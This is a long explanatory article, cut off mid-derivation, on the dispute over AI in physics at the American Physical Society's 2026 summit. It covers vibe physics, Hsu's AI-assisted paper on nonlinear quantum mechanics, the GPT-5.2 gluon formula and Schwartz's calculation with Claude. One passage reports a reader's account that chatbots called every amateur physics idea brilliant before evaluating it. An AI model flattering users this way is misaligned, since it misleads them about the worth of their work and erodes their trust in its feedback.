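# The dispute over AI and the future of physics at the American Physical Society's 2026 summit

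## The meeting, the speakers and the question in dispute

The Global Physics Summit is the annual meeting of the American Physical Society (APS), a nonprofit body with more than 50,000 members in universities, national laboratories and industry. In 2026 it ran from 15 to 20 March in Denver, Colorado, and online. According to APS News (2026), the society created the summit in 2025 by merging its long-running March and April meetings into a single gathering of all branches of physics, the largest in the world. A preview based on the society's press programme, *14,000 Physicists Descend on Denver for the Global Physics Summit* (2026), put the expected attendance at nearly 14,000. The meeting's online archive, *APS Global Physics Summit 2026* (American Physical Society, 2026), lists 12,233 presentations in 1,303 sessions. According to *Many-body effects at the world's largest physics conference*,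 a first-time attendee's account in Physics World, more than 80 sessions ran at once, so each person could attend only a small fraction of them.

Judging by the session titles, most of the programme had little to do with artificial intelligence and covered subjects such as superconductors, quantum computers, magnets, polymers and black holes. But AI stood out in journalists' accounts of the meeting. New Scientist headlined its 24 March report "How AI shook the world's largest meeting of physicists". Some months later, a physics reporter for the magazine who had attended the summit wrote in the Ultracold newsletter *World's best mathematicians discuss AI with me* that physicists of all kinds were "both captivated by and worried about" the growing use of AI in their science.

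The sharpest disagreement came in a three-hour session on careers, "Navigating the AI revolution: future-proofing your science career". *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes an audience of early-stage physicists who had come for practical advice and heard something closer to philosophy. "Vibe physics", a phrase that began as a joke, means doing theoretical physics by instructing an AI system in plain words. The first two speakers, Malachi Schram of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Hilary Egan of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, talked about using AI for well-defined jobs such as detecting equipment failure or finding ways to retrofit old buildings. The disagreement was between the two men who spoke next.

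Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, works on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to describe particles and their collisions. He estimates that working with AI has made his research about ten times faster. A month later, he sat on a Harvard panel whose speakers described research going "as much as tenfold" faster, according to *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026). In Denver he told the audience to expect machines that surpass human intelligence within five years.

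Matthew Ginsberg spoke next. He responded to the university physicist's case for AI by arguing that asking good questions remains human work. Ginsberg trained in theoretical physics, has worked in AI for about four decades and is employed by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, but he was speaking for himself.

At a separate "town hall" on AI that week, Sarah Demers argued that physics' standards of evidence stay the same whatever tools physicists use. Demers chairs Yale's physics department and the APS Panel on Public Affairs, which advises the society on policy and public statements. Quanta Magazine's profile of her, *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (September 2026), presents her as someone who thinks language models could both help and harm physics.

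### Specialised machine learning and language models

Physicists use the word "AI" for two rather different sorts of tool, and the quarrel in Denver was about only one of them.

The older sort is specialised machine learning, in which a model is trained for a single scientific task. Its makers give the model a set of examples, called the training data, and the model adjusts itself until it can handle new cases of the same kind. The model is often a neural network, in which numbers pass through layers of simple connected units, and training strengthens some connections and weakens others. The physicist decides beforehand what goes in, what should come out and how to score the result.

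Particle physicists cannot see the particles in a collision directly, so they infer what happened from detector readings, and they have long used machine learning to help (AIhub, 2026). The best-known case, which Malone (2026) describes in *AI's black box problem*, is the search for the Higgs boson in the early 2010s at the Large Hadron Collider, the giant accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, sometimes into two photons and sometimes into four lighter particles called leptons, but far more common processes leave much the same traces. Physicists used machine learning to sort the rare events from the common ones. According to a review that Malone cites, reaching the same sensitivity without it would have taken between 15% and 125% more data, depending on the measurement. That is a considerable saving, because the accelerator takes years to collect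 its data.

Since then, physicists have also used neural networks to compress collision data too large to store. Some networks now learn what ordinary collisions look like so that they can flag unusual ones without a theory that predicts what those will be. ATLAS, one of the collider's large experiments, published a search of this kind in 2024 and found no significant departure from known physics.

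AI has spread less evenly outside particle physics. Georgescu, in *Impact of AI in science*, describes an Institute of Physics study that drew on workshops and a survey of 700 physicists. According to the study, some areas of physics have used AI for decades, but it has become pervasive across the field only in the past five years. Smidt (2026) attributes the unevenness to differences between branches of physics in scale, equipment and what they accept as evidence.

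One of the summit's many examples of this older sort came from Simona Mei, a professor at the Université Paris Cité who co-chairs the galaxies collaboration for the Legacy Survey of Space and Time, a vast survey of the sky. Software that searches telescope images for faint galaxies also picks up artifacts, which are false marks created by the instrument or the processing. Any that slip through contaminate the catalogue and distort counts and averages drawn from it. Mei reported that AI had cut this contamination by 70%. According to APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026), she said this lets researchers "concentrate on the analysis of the data" and spend less time refining detection code. The article doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many false objects remain. Astronomers can still check this familiar type of claim by running the old and new methods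 on images with known artifacts and counting how many each method mistakes for galaxies.

A large language model (a "language model" or "model" from here on) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to written requests. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. The same model can draft a letter, explain a theorem, write a program or attempt an integral when asked in ordinary words. An AI agent is a language model that can also run programs, read and write files and carry out many steps towards a goal. Given a calculation, an agent can write code for it, run the code, fix errors and continue, with a person checking occasionally or not at all.

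When the reporter who writes Ultracold began covering science about five years earlier, researchers who boasted of using AI had usually automated one part of their work, such as sifting candidate materials for batteries. Very few of the scientists she spoke to were using chatbots. By the time of the summit, that had become common. Four of the attendees APS News interviewed regularly used generative AI to help write code. One of them, Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoctoral researcher at Virginia Tech, said that a coding task of four or five hours could take 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot.

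The two sorts of tool differ more in the job they do than in their machinery. Mei's field uses transformers, the same network design that underlies language models, but her networks do something an astronomer has specified and can score. When a language model returns ten pages of algebra, there is no score, so somebody has to go through the algebra or find an independent check. The tools also differ in ownership. Malone points out that particle physicists often build their own machine-learning programs and share them openly. The best-known language models are commercial products. This difference matters for reproducibility, which David Sutherland, a theorist at Glasgow whom Malone interviewed, ranks above understanding a model's inner workings.

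The two are becoming harder to distinguish. Egan told APS News that a couple of years earlier it was common to labour over a model for a single type of spectrum or data set, whereas general-purpose models can now handle many kinds of specialised data with few or no examples. CERN, meanwhile, plans to build a model trained on physical data that could be as big and flexible as a language model. *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) describes the project as "high-risk, high-gain".

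The distinction still matters to the March 2026 dispute because a physicist who approves of one sort of AI may not approve of the other. Mei, for example, calls neural networks essential to her work on galaxies, but in the same article she worries that AI's tendency towards consensus could hamper original thinking.

### How physicists divide the work

At the town hall, Demers said that physicists advance their field by generating hypotheses, conducting experiments, validating results, quantifying uncertainties and sharing what they have learned, though few people do all of these things.

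Theorists propose descriptions of nature and work out their consequences through derivations, approximations and computer calculations. They tend to work alone or in small groups. Experimenters design and build apparatus, keep it running, and turn raw readings into measurements with stated uncertainties. Some work with a few colleagues on experiments that fit on a laboratory table. Others belong to collaborations like ATLAS, where very large review committees check "basically everything that goes on", Caterina Doglioni of the University of Manchester told Malone.

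This division explains why the loudest claims about language models come from theory. Nearly everything a theorist produces is text, symbols or code, which language models can also read and write. Only part of an experimenter's work is like this. An AI agent can write the analysis program, but someone has to cool the detector and find the leak in the vacuum line. In materials science, however, robotic laboratories already make and test samples that an AI system has proposed, and feed the results back to choose the next batch.

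Doctoral students do a large share of the work on both sides while they train. In the United States a physics doctorate usually takes about six years. Students spend the first year mostly on courses, then join a supervisor, who tries to choose a safe first research problem for them. Schwartz calls this a second-year or "G2" problem (G for graduate), meaning a well-defined project with established methods and a near-certain result. The struggle is part of the point, because a student who spends a fortnight looking for a missing factor of two learns how the calculation works. In later years the problems become more open, the method may fail, and the student is expected to have more say in what to try. By the end, a good student can propose problems as well as solve them. Those who stay in research typically take one or more postdoctoral posts of a few years each, and some eventually get a permanent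 position and supervise students of their own.

In this arrangement, the supervisor gets a calculation done and the student learns by doing it. Beginners learn on work that is safe, well defined and a little tedious, which is also the work one would hand to a machine first. Malone asks how a field trains its future experts "if the work that once trained them disappears". A milder version of this concern already arises in daily work. Wrishik Naskar, a postdoctoral theorist at the DESY laboratory in Germany, told her that he goes to his supervisor when he gets stuck, while many people now ask ChatGPT first.

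### What a "threat to science" could mean

People who disagree about whether AI threatens physics may have different claims in mind. One is that AI can do physicists' work. Another is that jobs and training in physics will not survive AI. A third is that AI will harm the literature, the published results on which other physicists build. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

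Whether AI can do the work of physicists is the most testable of the questions in dispute. An examiner can give a model a problem whose answer is known to the examiner but has never appeared online, then check the model's answer. The results go out of date quickly. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of a set of unpublished theoretical problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. But testing a model on problems that somebody has already stated doesn't show whether it can find a problem worth stating, which is a separate ability.

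A model's test scores don't determine how it will affect jobs and training in physics. A model that does every routine calculation might leave physicists with more to do. Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave at the AI company Anthropic, took that view at the April panel that Pattison covered. He said that each answer raises further questions and that perhaps the field needs "more people, not fewer". A mediocre model could also do damage if departments decided it was a cheap enough substitute for a student, or if students leaned on it during the years when they should have been building skill. Evidence of these effects would have to come from admissions, hiring and what new doctors of physics can do unaided, and it would take years to gather.

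The reliability of the literature also depends on how much effort it takes to produce a plausible paper compared with checking one. Language models have made producing one much easier. Unless checking gets easier too, the burden falls, as Malone says, on readers and reviewers. A model that writes fluently can cause this trouble even if it is not good at physics, and one that writes well but calculates badly may be worse for the journals than one that does both well.

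Schwartz and Ginsberg argued mainly about what AI will be able to do, and in particular about whether people will still choose the research questions. Many in their audience had come to ask about jobs. Demers spoke about standards of proof, and a physicist could agree with her entirely and still think Schwartz was right about AI's future abilities.

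## Language models enter theoretical physics, 2025 to February 2026

A year before the Denver summit, many theorists had tried language models and were unimpressed. Jonathan Oppenheim, a quantum physicist at University College London, gave a typical view in April 2025. He called the models "pretty terrible at anything close to research level maths" but found the speed of their improvement astounding, according to the Foundational Questions Institute's *How Good Are LLMs at Maths and Physics?* (2025). By February 2026 a model had guessed a formula that a group of leading theorists had failed to find. Physicists got the results from these months with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which later models have surpassed, but the results shaped what people believed when they arrived in Denver.

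### Amateurs and "vibe physics"

"Vibe physics" is named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a chatbot and letting it write the code. By the summer of 2025 some people were claiming to do theoretical physics the same way. That August, the physics blogger behind 4gravitons wrote in *Microdosing Vibe Physics* that no one they had seen make the claim actually understood physics. The blogger described the most prominent claimants as technology entrepreneurs and the others as "random people on the internet". The science site Big Think had already published *Why "vibe physics" is the ultimate example of AI slop* (2025), where "slop" is the usual word for worthless machine-made material.

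The blogger objected to how the amateurs used chatbots, as well as to their ignorance. Physics has always depended partly on hunches, because nobody can test every possible model against all the evidence. A physicist considers a few models that resemble familiar ones, looks at the data colleagues find puzzling, and guesses which calculation will matter. Years of work on one type of problem improve those guesses. Experts also drop most bad ideas within a few words, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs before it checks anything. The amateurs supplied the hunch and asked the chatbot to check it. 4gravitons thought this was the wrong way round, because chatbots at the time were good at hunches and bad at checking, unless the check fitted into a short program or looked like a competition problem.

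One reader who had spent six months on such work with ChatGPT and Grok 3 commented under the post that the chatbots called every idea brilliant before evaluating it, and that the praise was addictive. The reader was still looking for a physicist who would discuss the hypothesis.

This objection is much weaker when the user can check the work, and Schwartz later adopted the phrase for work supervised by an expert. Some professionals were already getting better results than the amateurs. Alex Lupsasca, a black-hole theorist at Vanderbilt University, had thought ChatGPT useful mainly for proofreading grant proposals until he got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a paid version solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from a 1950s Norwegian mathematics journal, though it added a typo to the answer.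 In August 2025 a newer model took less than half an hour to do calculations like those behind a paper on black-hole symmetries that Lupsasca had published in June. Because his paper was already public, this was weaker evidence than an unpublished problem would have given, but it convinced him, and he joined OpenAI that October.

In November, OpenAI staff and academics, including Lupsasca, collected examples of such help in a paper. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) described cases from physics, astronomy, biology and other fields, including four new results in mathematics. It called these contributions "modest in scope but profound in implication".

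A position paper from June 2025, *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, suggested that language models were most likely to help with problems that have an enormous number of candidate answers, each of which a person or program can check quickly. One example is the search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, where the mathematical conditions for a good code are already known. The two best-known cases before the summit differed in this respect and had very different outcomes.

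### Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics

In late 2025 Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, announced what he believed was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. The article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), had passed peer review at Physics Letters B, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman publicised it. Hsu described the work in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*.

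The article is about a possible change to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state, a property physicists call linearity. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored theories in which the rule does depend on the state. Within months other physicists found serious faults, and Nicolas Gisin showed that such a theory would allow signals to travel faster than light. Much later, D. E. Kaplan and S. Rajendran proposed a version meant to avoid this problem, in which the rule at each point depends only on events in that point's past.

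Hsu had written a paper on the subject in 2014, and he began by testing how well several models understood it. GPT-5 summarised it perfectly, so he continued, and the model proposed approaching the question through a little-used formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist who examined the exchange in *AI's First Physics Paper*, noted that Hsu had given GPT-5 "a pretty big pointer" by telling it to consider the wavefunction of the whole field.

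The formulation starts from the fact that relativity has no universal "now". One can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and a slice may run ahead in one place and lag in another. Predictions should not depend on the slicing. Take two places, x and y, too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available. Pushing the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same final state as pushing it forward at y and then at x:

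$$\left[\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)},\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\right]|\Psi\rangle = 0$$

Here Ψ is the state, each fraction stands for a small push at one place, and the square brackets mean the difference between making the two pushes in one order and in the other. In the standard theory, the condition holds as long as the energy operators at x and y commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. GPT-5 suggested working out what the condition becomes when the rule depends on the state. Extra terms then appear because a push at y changes the state, which changes the rule at x.

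Hsu applied the condition to three theories. The Kaplan–Rajendran theory failed, and so did a version of Weinberg's theory in which the rule at one point depends on conditions at distant points. Weinberg's local version passed, provided operators at distant places commute. Hsu then argued that state-dependent evolution would stop them from commuting over time, so the local version would fail as well.

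Hsu had one model generate each step and others check it for mistakes. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, and took agreement between them as a sign that a step was sound. He also checked the paper himself. In *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of his podcast Manifold, he compared the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague" and described a fruitless detour into axiomatic field theory. A referee prompted the Kaplan–Rajendran test. The journal article's acknowledgements say AI was used "primarily" for checking results, formatting and exploring related work, but don't credit it with the main idea. A reader of Peter Woit's physics blog objected to the omission, an early example of the disputes over disclosure that journals later had to settle.

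Oppenheim first complained, in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that the paper was unnecessary because Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. On 7 December he updated the essay to add a more serious charge, that the condition tested for the wrong property. He explained in a short rebuttal, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the condition separates local theories from nonlocal ones, whether or not they are linear. An ordinary linear theory fails the test if its energy formula ties together distant points, and a nonlinear theory passes if everything in its formula refers to a single point.

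Oppenheim says the real obstacle involves entanglement, which the condition ignores. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite. In a Weinberg-type theory, the rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which is zero before anyone measures. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's now points down and its average spin is −1. This immediately changes the rule for his particle, however far away he is.

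Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, disputed a different step in February 2026. In his *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), he found mistakes in Hsu's argument that distant operators stop commuting. He then showed that Weinberg's local version does give the same predictions for every slicing. Semiclassical gravity, an established theory with an equation of this kind, would be impossible if Hsu were right. Oppenheim counts the faster-than-light problem as a violation of relativity's symmetry, while Diósi treats the two as separate and attributes the problem to measurement. But both reject the step Hsu needed to rule out Weinberg's local theory, and Kajuri also doubted it.

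Kajuri said he would have been "quite impressed" if one of his own graduate students had proposed the paper's central idea. He thought the result on the Kaplan–Rajendran theory could be valuable, since he knew of no published proof that this theory breaks causality. Oppenheim thought the old argument already covered the theory. Hsu replied under Oppenheim's essay that the question was worth another look because Kaplan and Rajendran believe they have escaped that argument. Kajuri also raised a 1994 theorem by Torre and Varadarajan, according to which the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that the theorem concerns evolution between widely separated slices and does not affect the small pushes in his condition. GPT-5 had not mentioned the theorem, although Torre and Varadarajan's paper has more than 100 citations.

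The critics have the better case on the main claim. The paper still offers a condition that detects certain nonlocal theories, and perhaps a new argument against one of them. The failed checks matter more for the later dispute. Models had agreed with one another, an experienced physicist had gone through the work and a journal had accepted it. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none of them noticed that the calculation answered a different question from the one in the title until he pointed it out. A second model can still catch errors such as a wrong sign. Oppenheim did not oppose the tools, and had used Claude to polish his rebuttal and simulate a round of peer review.

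### The gluon formula

There was a much better way to check the second case. Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict how they collide, theorists calculate a scattering amplitude, a number that determines the probability of a particular outcome. The standard method adds up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the collision could happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons.

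The enormous sum sometimes simplifies to a short formula. Every gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a formula for collisions in which exactly two gluons have minus helicity and the rest have plus. At "tree level", which includes only the simplest diagrams, those without loops, the formula has a single term for any number of gluons.

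The textbook result is that a gluon tree amplitude is zero if only one gluon has minus helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) reconsidered the counting argument behind this result in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. The calculation multiplies each arrow by either another arrow or a gluon's momentum. Theorists can choose a reference direction that makes all the arrows perpendicular to one another, so the product of any two arrows is zero. A nonzero term must therefore pair every arrow with a momentum, but at most n−2 momenta are available for the n arrows, so the amplitude is zero.

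The momentum of a massless particle splits into two mathematical factors. The argument fails when the first factors of different gluons line up, because the convenient choice of reference direction then involves dividing by zero. Guevara and colleagues call this arrangement "half-collinear" because the second factors need not line up. It cannot occur with ordinary momenta in ordinary spacetime, only with complex momenta or in a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. Physicists will never be able to measure this amplitude in an accelerator, but theorists study it for what it might reveal about the structure of the theory.

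The physicists Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that the amplitude was not zero in this case. Guevara found an expression for it, but it was very complicated, with 32 terms for just six gluons. They gave the problem to ChatGPT in spring 2025, and "it just fumbled", Strominger told the Harvard Gazette. In January 2026 Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, invited him to OpenAI to try again.

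This time GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results for three to six gluons and spotted a pattern. It worked in a restricted region where one minus gluon comes in and decays into n−1 plus gluons. There, its guess for the essential part of the amplitude was:

$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Each "sg" is a sign, +1 or −1, which depends on the second factors of the momenta of the gluons named in its subscript. Each bracket adds two signs and comes with a factor of one half. If the two signs in any bracket disagree, that bracket is zero and so is the whole amplitude. Otherwise, the amplitude is +1 or −1. For six gluons in this region, four brackets replace the 32 terms.

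According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an unreleased version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof uses a recursion, a step-by-step rule that builds the amplitude from every way of cutting the ordered list of gluons into blocks. In the restricted region, the outgoing gluons all have positive energy, so every block of two or more contributes zero. Only the cut into single gluons is left, and the remaining expression can be rearranged into the formula.

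The physicists spent a week going through the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. For the check, they used a standard recursion published by Frits Berends and Walter Giele in 1988, which is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. They also tested the formula against conditions that any correct amplitude must meet. When the energy of one gluon falls to zero, for example, the amplitude must reduce to the one for n−1 gluons times a known factor. The formula passed these tests, although this isn't apparent from its form.

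People soon disagreed about how much credit the model deserved. Lupsasca called the work "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics" by an AI. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, was more precise in its research roundup *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026). The model contributed the short formula, which the physicists had not found themselves, and this went beyond what Claude had done in Schwartz's closely supervised calculation. But people had chosen the problem and the half-collinear arrangement, drawing on an observation in earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Both companies have products to sell, but the paper itself supports Anthropic's division of the work. It credits Witten's observation and gives the lengthy results the model started from.

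Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study who had first encountered these processes about fifteen years earlier, was enthusiastic about the result but did not treat it as a leap of imagination. In comments published by OpenAI, he said that finding simple formulas had always been "fiddly" and that he had long suspected computers could do it. Strominger said his group might have found the trick on its own the next day, or might never have found it.

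The formula covers only one region, and the authors left open what these amplitudes mean for the wider theory. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. By August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) had cited the half-collinear case as the exception to the rule that such amplitudes vanish.

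Hsu's idea was arguably more original than the gluon formula, since GPT-5 suggested a line of research, while GPT-5.2 finished a problem that others had set up. But the formula was far easier to trust, because anyone can run the recursion for seven gluons and compare the results. Hsu had no comparable way to find out that his condition was the wrong test.

### The meeting in Princeton

In January 2026 David Kipping, a Columbia University astrophysicist with a popular YouTube channel, came across a closed meeting about AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. He described the meeting on his podcast, and Schwartz later called it an emergency meeting. The most detailed written account, *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, is a dramatic retelling of the podcast on a site for programmers, so its details are second-hand.

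By that account, about 30 people attended, including some who had written well-known programs for simulating galaxy formation. A senior astrophysicist, whom Kipping did not name, spoke for about 40 minutes. He said AI now wrote code an order of magnitude better than people, and nobody objected. He estimated that it could do about 90% of his intellectual work, but said the true figure might be anywhere from 60% to 99%. He had given AI agents control of his email, files and servers, and roughly a third of the room said they had done the same. He checked answers by putting them to several models in turn, much as Hsu had.

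In Kipping's own example, ChatGPT solved an integral he needed after the algebra program Mathematica had failed, and it showed each substitution. A numerical calculation confirmed the result. This is stronger evidence than the 90% figure, which is one man's impression of his own work and has a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong. The silence about coding is still some evidence, because many of those present had spent years writing large scientific programs.

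The word "emergency" may give the wrong idea of the mood. In the retelling, the speaker wanted his colleagues to adopt the tools faster and showed little patience for worries about privacy or ethics. Only the existence of such meetings has been independently confirmed. Sokol (2026) reported in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature for the journal *Science*, that the institute was among those that had "rushed to hold meetings" on language models and agents.

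Sokol also described a less friendly reception at New York University in September 2025. A visiting speaker ran a system called Denario during his talk, and finished papers appeared on the screen behind him, some plausible and some obviously silly. He told the audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more. Matthew Daunt, one of those students, thought even the best papers looked scientifically useless. Daunt's annoyance prompted David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the university, to write an essay arguing that astrophysics exists partly for the sake of the people who do it. Around 100 colleagues wrote to Hogg within days after it appeared in February.

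### Who decides whether theorists are replaced

Some forecasts went well beyond the results. Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that AI might produce papers on the level of Witten's or Arkani-Hamed's within about three years. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, on the 4gravitons blog, accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and asked what would then happen to physicists.

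The author argued that nobody would lose a job automatically. Universities budget separately for hiring and equipment, and they want people who can win grants, which an AI cannot apply for. Existing staff also influence which topics get new posts. Physicists might hand most of their work to AI themselves, but some subfields would welcome this and others would forbid it. Rich enthusiasts might pay for automated physicists, which would mostly work on subjects the enthusiasts had heard of. In each case, the pace of change depends on people's decisions and would differ between subfields.

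If 4gravitons is right, Schwartz's prediction in Denver that machines would be smarter than people within five years could come true and students would still know little about their prospects. They would not be guaranteed jobs even if, as Ginsberg replied, people ask the best questions. By the same reasoning, harm could come well before the machines are good enough, because governments that already want to cut research could use AI as a justification at any time. The author says little, though, about how individual supervisors decide whether to take on a student. In the account of Kipping's podcast, a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year and a subscription to a model $20 a month. Many supervisors could make that choice separately without any university adopting a policy.

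Peter Woit of Columbia's mathematics department, a long-standing critic of string theory, responded to Hsu's paper in December 2025 with a blog post titled *Theoretical Physics Slop*. He complained that his field had been producing worthless work for decades, and gave as an example a Harvard conference celebrating 25 years of a theory of extra dimensions that he considered badly overhyped. He argued that the field rewarded such papers and had no means of suppressing them, so he expected AI to bury it under a "tsunami of slop".

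A commenter who signed as Sabine shared the complaint but was more hopeful. She argued that once software could invent new particles and theories of gravity on demand, the absurdity would be obvious and journals would finally stop publishing such papers. Woit saw no reason why reviewers who had failed for years to tell good work from bad would now learn to.

The Denver panel defended the human role in physics by appealing to taste, the judgement of which problems are worth pursuing. Woit's complaint is a problem for that defence because, if he is right, the profession has not been choosing its papers by taste. Ginsberg's point may be true of the best physicists without describing how most papers get written.

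Oppenheim agreed that people publish too much. But in his essay on science slop, he argued that even dull human research helps sustain a community that trains students, remembers what others have tried and develops a shared sense of what is interesting. He saw no such benefit in papers produced by machines.

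## Schwartz's calculation with Claude, December 2025

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out every step of a long calculation, from the literature review to the last plot, if an expert told it in words what to do. The paper came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz bases his tenfold claim on this one project.

Schwartz described the work in *vibe physics*, a guest post for Anthropic published on 23 March 2026, three days after the Denver summit closed. Anthropic makes Claude and had an obvious interest in the outcome, and nearly all the information about how the work went comes from Schwartz. But he gives more space to Claude's failures than to its successes, and he put an early draft and Claude's working notes online, where several of the errors are still visible.

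### The C-parameter and its edge

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart and turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Sometimes the quark or antiquark radiates an energetic gluon, which makes a third jet. Physicists summarise the shape of each event in a single number and compare the distribution of that number over many events with the predictions of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. The C-parameter is one of these numbers, and experimenters have measured its distribution very precisely.

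The calculation starts from the momentum **p** of every particle in the event. These momenta go into a three-by-three table called the momentum tensor:

$$\Theta^{\alpha\beta}=\frac{1}{\sum_j|\mathbf{p}_j|}\sum_i\frac{p_i^{\alpha}\,p_i^{\beta}}{|\mathbf{p}_i|}$$

Here α and β each stand for one of the three directions of space. The tensor has three eigenvalues, λ1, λ2 and λ3, which measure how the event's momentum is spread among three perpendicular axes. They are never negative and they add up to 1. The C-parameter combines them:

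$$C=3(\lambda_1\lambda_2+\lambda_2\lambda_3+\lambda_3\lambda_1)$$

If two jets fly off back to back, all the momentum lies along one axis, so the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, and C is 0. If particles fly out evenly in every direction, each eigenvalue is 1/3 and C is 1.

With three particles, C is at most 3/4. Their momenta must add up to zero, so all three lie in one plane. That makes λ3 zero and leaves C = 3λ1λ2, with λ1 + λ2 = 1. The product of two numbers that add up to 1 is at most 1/4, which gives the limit of 3/4. Three massless particles reach this limit only if they have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees, an arrangement physicists call "Mercedes" after the car badge.

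An event with C above 3/4 needs at least one more particle and some momentum out of the plane. Close to the Mercedes arrangement, C exceeds 3/4 by about (3/2)λ3, where λ3 measures the momentum out of the plane. Extra radiation within the plane does not raise C above 3/4. Two of Claude's errors came from missing the need for out-of-plane momentum.

### Why the standard approximation fails

Theorists usually calculate such a distribution as a series in powers of the strong coupling, αs, which is about 0.118 at the energies in question. The first-order term describes events with three particles. In this term, the number of events per unit of C approaches a finite, nonzero value as C rises to 3/4, then drops abruptly to zero. It doesn't fade out gradually, even though only the Mercedes arrangement reaches 3/4, because C changes very slowly near that arrangement. C falls with the square of the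 distance from it, so the arrangements with C within a small amount of 3/4 fill an area proportional to that amount.

The second-order term has a worse problem, which Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber identified in 1997. Anthropic's *Task 1.2*, a file of Claude's notes on their paper, explains why. A correction can be "real", meaning that the event emits an extra gluon, or "virtual", meaning that it emits a gluon and reabsorbs it. Each kind becomes infinite for gluons of very low energy, and normally the two infinities cancel. But a virtual correction leaves only three particles, so it contributes only up to C = 3/4. Just above that edge, nothing cancels the infinity from the real corrections.

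To describe what happens there, let δ = (8/3)(C − 3/4) measure the distance above the edge, and let A be the first-order coefficient just below it. The second-order coefficient behaves like

$$B(C)\approx A\left[(2C_F+C_A)\ln^2\delta+\left(3C_F+\frac{\beta_0}{2}\right)\ln\delta\right]$$

The constants C_F = 4/3 and C_A = 3 describe how strongly quarks and gluons radiate, and β0 describes how the coupling changes with energy. As δ shrinks to zero, the squared logarithm grows without limit, and the predicted number of events per unit of C goes to infinity. No experiment would show such a spike. Calculating the third-order term would not help, because it contains still higher powers of the logarithm.

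Resummation deals with this by adding up the largest terms at every order. Catani and Webber found that they form an exponential. Just above the edge, the height of the distribution becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}A\left(1-e^{-x}\right),\qquad x=\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}(2C_F+C_A)\ln^2\delta$$

Expanding the exponential and keeping only the first term reduces the bracket to x, which is the spike again. The full exponential vanishes as δ goes to zero, so the height settles at its value just below the edge. At δ = 0.01, for example, x is about 2.3. The second-order logarithm alone would make the distribution more than twice as high as it is below the edge, while the resummed formula makes it about 90% as high. Resummation turns the step into a smooth slope, which Catani and Webber named a "Sudakov shoulder".

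They had included only the largest logarithm at each order. Getting the next-largest ones as well, which physicists call next-to-leading logarithmic accuracy, requires knowing where each logarithm comes from. A factorisation theorem supplies this by splitting the prediction into parts:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{d\delta}\sim H\otimes J_q\otimes J_{\bar q}\otimes J_g\otimes S$$

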